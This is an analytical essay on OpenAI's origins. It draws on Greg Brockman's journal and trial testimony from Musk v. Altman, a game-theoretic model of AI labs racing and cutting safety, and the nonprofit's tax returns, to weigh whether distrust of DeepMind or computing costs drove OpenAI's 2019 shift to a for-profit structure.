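Brockman kept a journal of meetings and his own thoughts. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned him about it in front of the jury on 4 May 2026. In the best-known entry, Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to 3DTested's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk*, he added that accepting Musk's terms "nukes two things": "our ability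 to choose" and "the economics".

Reports disagree about when Brockman wrote this entry. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) dates it to 21 August 2018, which is almost certainly wrong, because Musk had left the board six months earlier and was no longer offering terms. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) dates it to 2017. Atkins's *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (2026) reports that Brockman wrote it days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, which points to the autumn of 2017, after the talks had collapsed.

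The share table from that September suggests what Brockman may have meant by "the economics". It gave him 11.01% of the company, so his shares would have reached $1 billion only if the company was worth about $9.1 billion. In August he had wanted the four founders to own equal shares. With 15.77% still left for everyone else, that would have given him about 21%, and the company would have needed to be worth about $4.7 billion. Musk's terms therefore nearly doubled the valuation Brockman needed, though these figures ignore the new shares that later investors would have bought.

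Brockman told the jury that there was "a lot of context" and that the line was an "expression of a frustration, not a plan", Luciano-Adams reported. He said he had been choosing between accepting Musk's terms and parting with him, and was asking himself which he would be happy with. He also testified that compensation was "certainly secondary to the mission" and that when he got his stake in 2018, nothing suggested OpenAI would succeed financially (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026)).

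Brockman had been more forthcoming in his sworn pretrial deposition. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026), he accepted that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive but said "it definitely mattered". This is probably his most reliable answer, because it did not help him in the lawsuit. It is also compatible with his explanation in court. He may well have been frustrated, but somebody who asks which of two paths leads to a billion dollars gives some weight to money. In another diary entry, quoted in Random Chaos' *Musk's lawyers grill OpenAI's Brockman over diary entries revealing profit motives*, he wrote that "making the money for us sounds great".

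In January 2026, OpenAI complained that Musk was quoting Brockman's journal selectively, and it published longer extracts from 6 November 2017. The extracts help Brockman on some points. Musk's lawyers had quoted Brockman's remark that it would be "morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. Brockman wrote this as a reason not to do so, and he testified that he was thinking of voting Musk off the board.

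The extracts that OpenAI published also show how Brockman and Sutskever ranked their options. Their first choice was a public benefit corporation with acceptable rules on control, their second was a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding", and their third was to quit and start something of their own. If they had mainly wanted to get rich, they would hardly have ranked a nonprofit above a new company they could own. But OpenAI didn't discuss the $1 billion line in its post, and the extracts also contain an awkward admission about Musk: "the true answer is that we want him out."

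When the judge sent the case to trial that month, she found that Brockman's notes could be read in more than one way, one of which would support Musk's claim of fraud, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026) recounts. The jury did not have to choose between these readings because it decided that Musk had sued too late.

Molo used two other facts to portray Brockman as greedy. In 2015 Brockman told Marissa Mayer, then the head of Yahoo, that he would give OpenAI $100,000, but he never did. In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a stake worth about $10 million in the company that held Altman's family assets. The stake gave Brockman a financial reason to side with Altman against Musk in their split, but no obvious reason to race DeepMind.

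Brockman's journal is good evidence that by the autumn of 2017 he wanted to get rich from OpenAI. By then OpenAI had been competing with DeepMind for nearly two years. He may have hoped for a fortune all along, but before that summer no arrangement would have made him rich if OpenAI succeeded. OpenAI therefore raced before it had investors and before its founders had a clear way to profit from winning. But several of them cared about money from the start, and for the last 20 months of the period, racing and hopes of profit coexisted.

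### A model of a race without money

Two years before OpenAI existed, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled mathematically how a race to build AI could become dangerous. In the model, each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

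Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that don't know how capable either of them is, and let *μ* be 0.8. If one of them cuts its safety by 0.01, two things happen:

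- **It wins more often.** Its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 0.8, or 0.0125. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains 0.0125 × *s* × *e*.
- **Its wins become riskier.** It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, so it loses 0.01 × ½, or 0.005.

Suppose both teams start with complete safety, so that *s* is 1. At an enmity of 0.2, the gain from cutting safety is 0.0025, which is less than the loss of 0.005, so neither team cuts. At an enmity of 1, the gain is 0.0125, so each team cuts and keeps cutting as the other does. Winning becomes less attractive as *s* falls, because the winner's AI is less likely to work. The teams stop when *s* reaches 0.4, where the gain has shrunk to 0.005. For *n* teams, *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), with a maximum of 1.

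| Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Risk of disaster | Risk if both teams know each other's capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |

The last column is higher because a team that knows it is only slightly ahead can't take many precautions without losing its lead. In that version of the model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If DeepMind was as far ahead in 2017 as Musk believed, it could have taken every precaution and still won. OpenAI would have given DeepMind a reason to skip precautions only by catching up.

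Extra teams also increase the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, a third team raises it from 20% to 47% in the first version.

Money plays no part in the model. Armstrong and colleagues once call a successful project "profitable", but the word doesn't affect any of the equations. A profit motive could still be one source of enmity. A company that would lose its market if a rival won has the same reason to cut corners on safety as a team that expects its rival to become a dictator.

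OpenAI's founders feared that Hassabis would create a dictatorship. Their enmity towards him, measured from 0 (indifferent to who wins) to 1, was 1 if they thought his dictatorship would be as bad as a disaster. Brockman's "better red than dead" email of January 2018 implies a lower number, because he preferred losing the race to everyone dying. In the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI promised to behave as if its enmity towards a trustworthy rival were close to 0.

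The model treats all teams as equally trustworthy, so it leaves out the founders' main argument for OpenAI, which was that it would be a better winner than Google. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the paper, objected that developers may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. The model explains how the founders' fears could have led to danger without any profit motive, but there is no evidence that this happened before 2019. OpenAI's record up to then shows plenty of enmity and haste, but no precautions that it gave up.

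### Distrust between rivals

On one reading, distrust between the laboratories was enough to start a race. This would make the race a coordination failure, in which each side acts sensibly given what it expects of the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Musk's choice of DeepMind as the enemy supports this reading. If he had been worried mainly about commercial competition, Facebook should have concerned him at least as much, since it was outbidding DeepMind for researchers.

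Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, blames OpenAI's founders for the distrust. In 2021 he argued on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" in the field. He thought the harm was so great that nothing else the people involved had done in their lives mattered by comparison. His remarks set off a debate on LessWrong titled *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*.

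One participant asked what cooperation OpenAI was supposed to have ruined. A critic of OpenAI replied that two leading laboratories are much harder to coordinate than one. He added that OpenAI's publications had drawn new competitors into the field, and that its talk of openness would pressure careful laboratories to publish when they shouldn't. But he conceded that a race may have been inevitable, and thought that founding DeepMind would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first.

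Others doubted that cooperation would have lasted without OpenAI. One argued that AI is a harder problem than nuclear weapons because it takes so little capital to develop. That argument no longer holds for the leading systems, which now cost billions of dollars. Only a few organizations can build them, which should make an agreement easier to reach. Another participant defended openness as a way to build trust, noting that nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia depended on each side being able to check the other's actions. The critic answered that leading laboratories could share information with one another without publishing it.

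The events of 2015 give Yudkowsky's charge some support. Musk had invested in DeepMind and hosted the first meeting of its oversight board, and Hassabis still hoped that the best researchers would work as one team. OpenAI's launch ended whatever trust there was between Musk and Hassabis. But the board met only once, and the cooperation that OpenAI disrupted depended on goodwill among a few people and hadn't committed Google to anything. OpenAI's founders probably spoiled a small chance of something better.

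The term "coordination failure" also doesn't fit the founders perfectly, because it assumes both sides would have liked to cooperate. Musk and Altman agreed on their plan before the board had met, and there is little sign that they tried to reach an understanding with Hassabis first. In his email to staff on launch day, Musk wrote that with the right people and direction, "OpenAI will prevail."

### Google's commercial power

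The other reading is that OpenAI may not have been seeking profit itself, but it was reacting to DeepMind, which could spend so much because its owner was extremely profitable. Hassabis had wanted to keep DeepMind independent, but he sold it to Google after large companies bid up the price of researchers. Alphabet's profits then funded the laboratory, which didn't need to earn anything. Without that money, DeepMind would have been a small company struggling to keep its staff, and Musk would have had much less to fear.

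OpenAI's founders were also businesspeople and approached the problem as businesspeople. Altman ran a firm that funds startups, so when he decided Google was ahead, he proposed starting a competitor. Brockman recruited with stock and bonuses, and Musk made what Molo called "closing calls" to win over candidates. Musk's launch-day email to the charity's staff had the subject line "The OpenAI Company".

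The journalist Karen Hao takes this kind of argument further in her book about OpenAI, holding that Altman's talk of AGI as unstoppable hides deliberate choices that served to build an empire, according to expanding.mind's *Empire of AI*, an online outline of the book. That is a fair challenge to the reasoning in his May 2015 email. But the outline associates OpenAI's winner-takes-all strategy with the period after Altman took charge, so it helps less to explain why the nonprofit raced in 2015 and 2016.

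Whatever habits Brockman brought from the startup world, his views on business also seem to have changed over time. In 2023 he proposed a revision of the Charter and told the board that OpenAI had come to see capitalism as "a positive force" and no longer as a constraint, Luciano-Adams reported. The board never approved the revision.

The two readings are more compatible than their supporters tend to suggest. Google's profits made DeepMind a powerful rival, and OpenAI's founders distrusted Hassabis and Page so much that a DeepMind victory seemed intolerable. Because the founders had experience with startups, a competing laboratory seemed like the natural response, though they could have put the same effort into regulation or a better oversight board. Of these factors, distrust best explains why OpenAI began racing, because it appears in the founders' emails from the beginning, while hopes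 of profiting from OpenAI itself became important only in 2017.

One counterexample is enough to refute the idea that only organizations seeking profit will race, and OpenAI's early years provide it. They can't show that AI laboratories would race without commercial pressure, because OpenAI's main rival belonged to one of the world's most profitable companies. The nuclear arms race is better evidence for that, since neither the American nor the Soviet government sought profit. OpenAI's early years also can't show how much a profit motive adds to a race that has already begun. As a charity, OpenAI wanted to keep up with Google but could afford only a small part of the cost, and it began to spend on anything like Google's scale only after taking investors' money.

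## Whether computing costs or racing caused the 2019 change

OpenAI's leaders have given the same main reason for creating OpenAI LP since they announced it, which is that a charity could not pay for the computing power they needed. Altman told the jury in May 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The argument has three premises:

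1. Building AGI takes billions of dollars of compute.
2. Donations could not supply that much money.
3. OpenAI had to build AGI itself, and soon.

The first two claims don't establish the conclusion. A charity that can't afford a giant computer can do other work, wait for prices to fall, or help an organization that already has one. OpenAI could dismiss these options only if it had to build AGI itself, and soon, so the argument also depends on racing. The founders wanted somebody other than Google to build AGI first, and DeepMind had a head start, so they thought they had to hurry.

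The best reply is that AGI would have cost more than a charity could raise even if DeepMind had never existed. In July 2017 Sutskever guessed that it would take up to $10 billion of hardware. A charity raising $50 million a year, roughly what OpenAI received in 2018, would need 200 years to collect that much. On this view, the race could only have hastened a change that OpenAI's costs would have forced anyway.

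### Waiting for cheaper computers

The reply overlooks how quickly computing power gets cheaper. Suppose that from 2019 a charity had saved $30 million a year for hardware, about what OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2018. Suppose also that a dollar bought 49% more computing power each year, the rate Epoch AI finds for the period since 2023. After nine years, the savings would almost have matched the price:

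Savings: 9 × $30 million = $270 million

Price: $10 billion ÷ 1.49⁹ ≈ $276 million

If prices had halved only every two years, the charity would have had to wait about ten years. At the faster rate, it would have needed about 14 years even if Sutskever's estimate was ten times too low. Changing only the date can also change the source of the money, because donors might be able to afford by 2028 what only investors could pay for in 2019.

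Waiting for chips to get cheaper would have been impractical. The charity would have had no money for large experiments in the meantime, and Sutskever thought researchers needed big computers to find the ideas that AGI still lacked. Many of the staff would have left. Chips also got cheaper partly because companies in a hurry were buying so many of them. Still, the calculation shows that the price of compute can't force a charity to take investors' money unless the charity also has a deadline.

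Judging by the documents, OpenAI's urgency came mostly from competition, although people can also want AGI early because they expect it to cure diseases, or because they are ambitious researchers who don't like to wait. The draft announcement that Altman sent Musk in March 2019 gave other laboratories' growing spending on compute as the reason OpenAI needed to speed up. Altman also testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead that the project would be hopeless, as Wang (2026) reports in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Google's lead would not have made the project hopeless if the aim had only been to build AGI eventually.

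### What the witnesses told the jury

Altman testified that the Dota win of August 2017 made the founders realize they had to raise a great deal of money for computers, because this was the only way to improve AI quickly (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He recalled Musk saying immediately afterwards that they should "figure out how to get way more capital" (O'Brien, 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*). Sutskever also testified that the win began the discussion of a for-profit company.

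The emails show that both men had the order slightly wrong. The founders had been discussing a big expansion and a for-profit company since July, before the win made the expansion look more worthwhile.

Altman said that Musk then stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million, which left OpenAI close to running out of money. Altman and Brockman raised about $50 million from donors, which Altman called far short of the hundreds of millions, and eventually billions, that the mission required. After Musk left the board, the remaining directors approved a for-profit subsidiary.

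Altman was a defendant, and Musk wanted the court to remove him from his job. Altman has no direct shares in OpenAI, but he told the court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator. He also has stakes worth nearly $2 billion in the fusion company Helion and $600 million in Stripe, both of which have deals with OpenAI, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. He therefore has several reasons to defend the 2019 change, though the tax returns confirm that OpenAI was short of money.

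Sutskever's explanation was more scientific. "You need the big computer because the brain is a big computer," he told jurors, citing its hundred billion neurons and hundred trillion connections. When the judge asked how more computing had helped OpenAI, he compared it to "the difference between an ant and a cat". He added, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* also reports that he described "reasonable success" in seeking donations, but said everyone had agreed on OpenAI becoming a for-profit.

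Sutskever's reasoning doesn't depend on Google, so it is the clearest testimony that OpenAI would have needed big computers even without a rival. His comparison with a brain doesn't show how much they would cost or when OpenAI would need them, though. His stake in OpenAI is worth about $7 billion, so he has a reason to defend the company's structure. But he had less reason than Altman to protect its leaders, since he helped remove Altman in 2023 and left the next year to start a competing laboratory.

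Nadella testified that Microsoft had supported OpenAI with discounted computing but could no longer afford to "once the bill started going up". An investment with a possible return was easier to accept. Microsoft was large enough to afford the extra computing in 2017, but it wanted something in return. That year one of its executives called an extra cost of about $150 million a non-starter, yet less than two years later the company invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Altman said in October 2019 that the investment was cash, not computing credits (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*).

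Microsoft was also a defendant, and it has gained a lot from the change. CP24's *Musk wanted 90% of OpenAI, Altman says in high-stakes trial* (2026) reports that Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI and that Nadella said he was "very proud" of the investment, which is now worth more than ten times as much. Still, his testimony about the discounts fits Microsoft's emails from 2017. OpenAI could not have relied on a supplier's generosity for much longer.

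### Stanford's $3 billion and Altman's $200 billion

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that OpenAI could have raised the money from philanthropists, and asked Altman, "You know that Stanford raised $3 billion, right?" Altman answered that he didn't believe he could have got $200 billion into a nonprofit through philanthropy. Reporters recorded this answer differently. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports Altman as saying that nothing he could have done would have put "much more than $200 billion" into a nonprofit.

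The figure was the value of the OpenAI Foundation's shares. With the company valued at $852 billion, the foundation's 26% stake would be worth about $222 billion. Altman was surely right that no donor would have given a small laboratory that much. But he was comparing donations with what the shares were worth in 2026, and in 2019 OpenAI needed enough money for the next few years, not $200 billion.

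Molo's example addresses this need better, but Stanford is an unusual charity. It has generations of rich graduates and a large staff that asks them for money. Vanian mentions another big fundraiser, United Way, which says it collects $4.6 billion a year. By contrast, Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, an online copy of OpenAI's 2018 tax return, shows no fundraising activities and no spending on fundraising. Altman and Brockman did approach rich people themselves, but the return suggests that they turned to investors without first trying to build the kind of fundraising operation that large charities have.

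Altman had expressed this view of the cost before the trial. At a conference in San Francisco on 3 October 2019, he said that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably." He had already chosen investors by then and was presumably hoping to attract more. Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, told O'Brien that nonprofit money can pay for big things but that AI was a risky bet in those years. The risk worried both investors and donors, but investors could hope for a large return if AI succeeded.

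### The nonprofit's accounts

The charity's tax returns can be used to check the testimony. The table's donation and spending figures come from ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, and most of the pay and computing figures come from Siviq. The 2017 cloud computing figure comes from EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia, and the 2019 pay figure comes from OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020.

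| Year | Donations | Total spending | Pay and benefits | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | At least $6.7 million | Not known |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $15.8 million | $7.9 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $15.4 million | $30.6 million |
| 2019 (charity only) | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | $0.6 million | Not known |

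Spending in 2019 looks tiny because most of the work and staff had moved to OpenAI LP, which does not appear in the charity's return.

OpenAI's spending on cloud computing rose by $22.7 million between 2017 and 2018, nearly all of the $22.9 million rise in its total spending, while the cost of staff fell slightly. This is the best evidence that computing costs drove OpenAI towards investors, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But OpenAI partly chose those costs. It had decided to take on the five-player version of Dota, and it was trying to keep up with DeepMind, whose total expenses in 2017 were $442 million, about 15 times OpenAI's.

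Giving was also weaker in 2018 than it appears in the table. According to OpenAI's *Schedule O*, a set of notes attached to the 2018 return, donors had promised $20 million of that year's donations in 2017. Counted by the year of the promise, donations fell from $53.2 million in 2017 to $29.9 million in 2018, the year Musk left the board. Altman's figure of $50 million may be the 2018 total, in which case it includes the $20 million promised in 2017.

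At the end of 2018 the charity had about $19 million in cash, enough for four or five months. It had $23.8 million in liabilities, mostly deferred revenue (money received but not yet earned). Its assets exceeded its liabilities by only $2.2 million. That December Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, so he must have been counting on money that hadn't arrived, most likely from investors.

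### How much Musk gave

Musk's own accounts of his donations vary widely. He pledged $1 billion in 2015, and in 2022 he texted Altman that he had "provided almost all the funding". In 2023 he wrote on X that he had given about $100 million. Bloomberg reports that he said in court it was $38 million "in strict monetary terms". That sum includes rent for OpenAI's offices.

Altman testified that Musk gave 28% of the nonprofit's funding from 2015 to 2020 (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). The tax returns support this figure. Donations from 2016 to 2020 came to $133.2 million, 28% of which is $37.3 million. Musk's claim in late 2017 that he had provided 70% of the cash is also plausible. Donations by the end of that year came to $47 million, 70% of which is about $33 million. Musk was therefore OpenAI's dominant donor when the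 for-profit talks began, and others gave most of the money after that.

Altman also donated less than planned. He had agreed to give $10 million a year but testified that he donated $3.75 million and gave early employees shares he owned in other companies, worth "a multiple of that", Bloomberg reports. Gabe Newell of Valve gave more than $20 million, PC Gamer reports.

Donations didn't cover OpenAI's plans partly because the founders who had pledged the most didn't give what they had pledged. If donors had paid the 2015 pledge in full, OpenAI would have received about as much from them as Microsoft invested in 2019.

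### How long donations could have lasted

How long a given sum would have lasted depends mainly on how fast spending grew. OpenAI spent 80% more in 2018 than in 2017. The table starts in January 2019 and compares steady spending with spending that kept rising by 80% a year.

| Amount | Spending stays at $51.5 million a year | Spending grows 80% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million, as raised by Altman and Brockman | 1 year | 6 months |
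| $1 billion, as pledged in 2015 | 19 years | Almost 4 years |
| $3 billion, as in Molo's example | 58 years | 5½ years |
| $10 billion, as in Sutskever's memo | 194 years | 7½ years |

A gift on Stanford's scale would have kept an OpenAI growing 80% a year going until the middle of 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT came out. But OpenAI grew much faster than that. It spent $12.5 billion in 2024, including $7.8 billion on research and development, and about $34 billion in 2025, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Some of this went on serving and attracting customers, which a charity without a product would not have had to do, but research and development alone cost more in 2024 than United Way says it raises in a year.

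The early language models were much cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost a few million dollars, and GPT-2 cost a small fraction of that. OpenAI's cloud budget for 2018 could have paid for GPT-3's final run several times over.

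The final training run is only part of the cost, since researchers first run many smaller experiments, some of which fail. They also need access to a large enough cluster, and Microsoft built the one OpenAI used. But a charity with $30 million a year for compute could plausibly have produced GPT-3 if a cloud company had been willing to rent it the machines.

OpenAI couldn't have relied on donations for long. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training leading models has grown about 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, if a training run cost $4 million in 2020, one equally close to the front would have cost $14 million in 2021, $49 million in 2022 and $172 million in 2023. Donations at their 2018 level could therefore have kept OpenAI near the front until about 2021. Its leaders were right that donations would fall short, but in March 2019 they probably had two or three years before the gap became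 impossible to close, if donors kept giving.

OpenAI needed investors because compute was expensive and because it wanted to grow as fast as its rivals, and either reason alone would probably not have been enough. The 2018 accounts show that without the cloud bill, OpenAI would have spent $20.9 million that year, well below the $29.9 million it received in new donations. If compute had been cheap, it could have competed with DeepMind and remained a charity. Those donations would also have covered everything OpenAI spent in 2017, including computing, so it could have remained a charity if it had been content to stay that size.

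### Pay, Musk's departure, personal gain and control

OpenAI also needed to keep its staff. After Musk told Brockman in February 2016 to raise its offers, the charity paid Ian Goodfellow $808,243 that year, more than the $765,000 a year in cash and stock that Brockman had listed for him at Google. It paid Sutskever $1.9 million, though he had turned down $6 million a year from Google to join. Goodfellow isn't among the highest-paid staff in the charity's 2017 tax return, and Karpathy left for Tesla in June 2017, so high salaries weren't always enough to keep people.

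As a charity, OpenAI couldn't offer employees shares, as Google and Tesla could. Ruwitch writes that the founders wanted a company to attract top talent as well as to raise money, and OpenAI's 2020 return describes OpenAI LP as a way "to help rapidly scale investments in compute and talent". Pay was therefore a cause of the change, but a smaller one than compute. Doubling everybody's pay and benefits in 2018 would have cost another $15.4 million, about half of the cloud bill. Pay was also partly a cost of racing, because OpenAI had to match its rivals' salaries.

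Musk's withdrawal made the shortage worse. His $5 million a quarter would have covered almost two-fifths of OpenAI's spending in 2018, and Altman testified that he and the others felt "left for dead". But the founders were discussing a for-profit company before Musk stopped paying, and he supported the idea. His $20 million a year was also only 0.2% of the $10 billion in Sutskever's memo. The loss of his larger promise mattered more. In a counterclaim against Musk, OpenAI (2025) stressed that he had "pledged $1 billion in donations".

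Some of the founders also hoped to get rich, as Brockman's journal shows. Bloomberg Law reports that when Brockman disclosed that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, Molo asked why he hadn't given most of it to the foundation. The hope of getting rich made a company more attractive to Brockman, but it can't explain why the computing bill almost quadrupled in a year. It is also a poor explanation for Altman's actions, since he led the change in 2019 and took no direct shares, though his other investments could still have benefited from OpenAI's growth.

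The struggle for control influenced what kind of company OpenAI became more than whether it created one. Altman testified that Musk at one point suggested taking 90% of the shares, well above the 51% in the September 2017 table. He also said that Musk offered to let him run an AI unit at Tesla, which felt like a "vague, lightweight threat" to crush OpenAI with or without him. Tesla could have paid for at least some of the computers, but OpenAI's leaders refused because they wanted to stay independent, even if that meant giving up compute. To some extent, they applied the same standard to investors by leaving the nonprofit in charge of OpenAI LP.

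### A smaller laboratory, public money or another project

The founders had already rejected the token sale and the merger with Tesla, but OpenAI had at least three other alternatives to taking investors' money.

OpenAI could have become a small AI safety laboratory. In 2018 pay and benefits for its 113 employees cost $15.4 million, so donors could have supported a laboratory of that size and still paid for a fair amount of computing. It could have studied how to make AI systems do what people want, tested other companies' models and published the results. OpenAI had ruled this out when it committed in its Charter to staying on the cutting edge. Its position had some merit, because Google could have ignored a small laboratory's advice, and some safety problems appear only in very capable systems. But a leading laboratory also pushes its competitors to move faster. In the published emails,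 OpenAI's leaders never explained why they expected the benefit to outweigh that drawback.

Public money was another option, since governments already pay for expensive scientific equipment such as particle accelerators. The published emails contain no application for a large public grant, so it is unclear whether any government would have agreed. A government would probably have moved slowly and wanted a say in how people used the technology, including for military purposes. This was a serious drawback for founders who feared any single body controlling AGI. Microsoft also wanted influence in return for its money, but it could decide quickly.

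The cheapest alternative was to help another project. Google already had the computers, so OpenAI's researchers could have worked on safety with DeepMind without OpenAI raising more money. The Charter allowed this only if OpenAI trusted the other project, and OpenAI's founders didn't trust Hassabis or Google.

Testimony from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, helps explain why they wouldn't consider it. Wang reports that Russell told the court that whichever company developed AGI first "would have a very big advantage" and a growing lead. Anyone who believes this and distrusts the likely winner has a strong reason not to help that company. But Russell, whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour, thought the winner-take-all contest itself threatened humanity, so the same belief is also a reason not to add another competitor.

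OpenAI had to build AGI itself because its founders distrusted DeepMind, and it had to do so soon because DeepMind was moving quickly. If the founders had trusted Hassabis, they could have left Google to pay the billions of dollars that AGI required.

### Scaling as a choice

Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* (2025) that OpenAI chose to pursue ever larger models, and that nothing about AI forced it to. The field's history partly supports her, since Google's researchers invented the transformer with little compute, and a laboratory interested mainly in new ideas could have stayed small. OpenAI would reply that scale worked. Every leading developer now trains its models with enormous amounts of compute, and no approach that uses less has produced anything as capable. This answers the technical part of Hao's argument, but OpenAI had still set itself the goal of building the most capable system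 as soon as possible.

Twelve former OpenAI employees made a narrower criticism in a brief filed with the court in April 2025. They argued that the nonprofit's control over the business was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people like them. They objected to the company's plan at the time to weaken that control, not to its 2019 decision to take investors' money. Their position is compatible with OpenAI's claim that it needed the money, because needing capital doesn't by itself require a charity to give up control.

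OpenAI argued in court that the change had been good for the charity. Altman testified that each investment and each new structure was the best way to fund the nonprofit, which now owns one of the largest charitable fortunes in the world. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff called the nonprofit "an illusion" that had no employees from 2018 to 2024. He exaggerated, since its tax return for 2020 lists 11 employees and $10.25 million in grants. But the charity had little money of its own to spend for more than five years after the change, and it had only $14.7 million in assets at the end of 2024. Altman said that its main asset was its stake in the company, which it couldn't easily sell, and that it had been unable to make grants "until very recently".

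Even if the Foundation eventually spends its fortune well, that doesn't show that OpenAI had no choice in 2019. The amount of money OpenAI needed was also never fixed, because it rose whenever other companies spent more. Daily Journal reports that Altman told the jury OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits only after its leaders changed their minds about what it needed to remain competitive.
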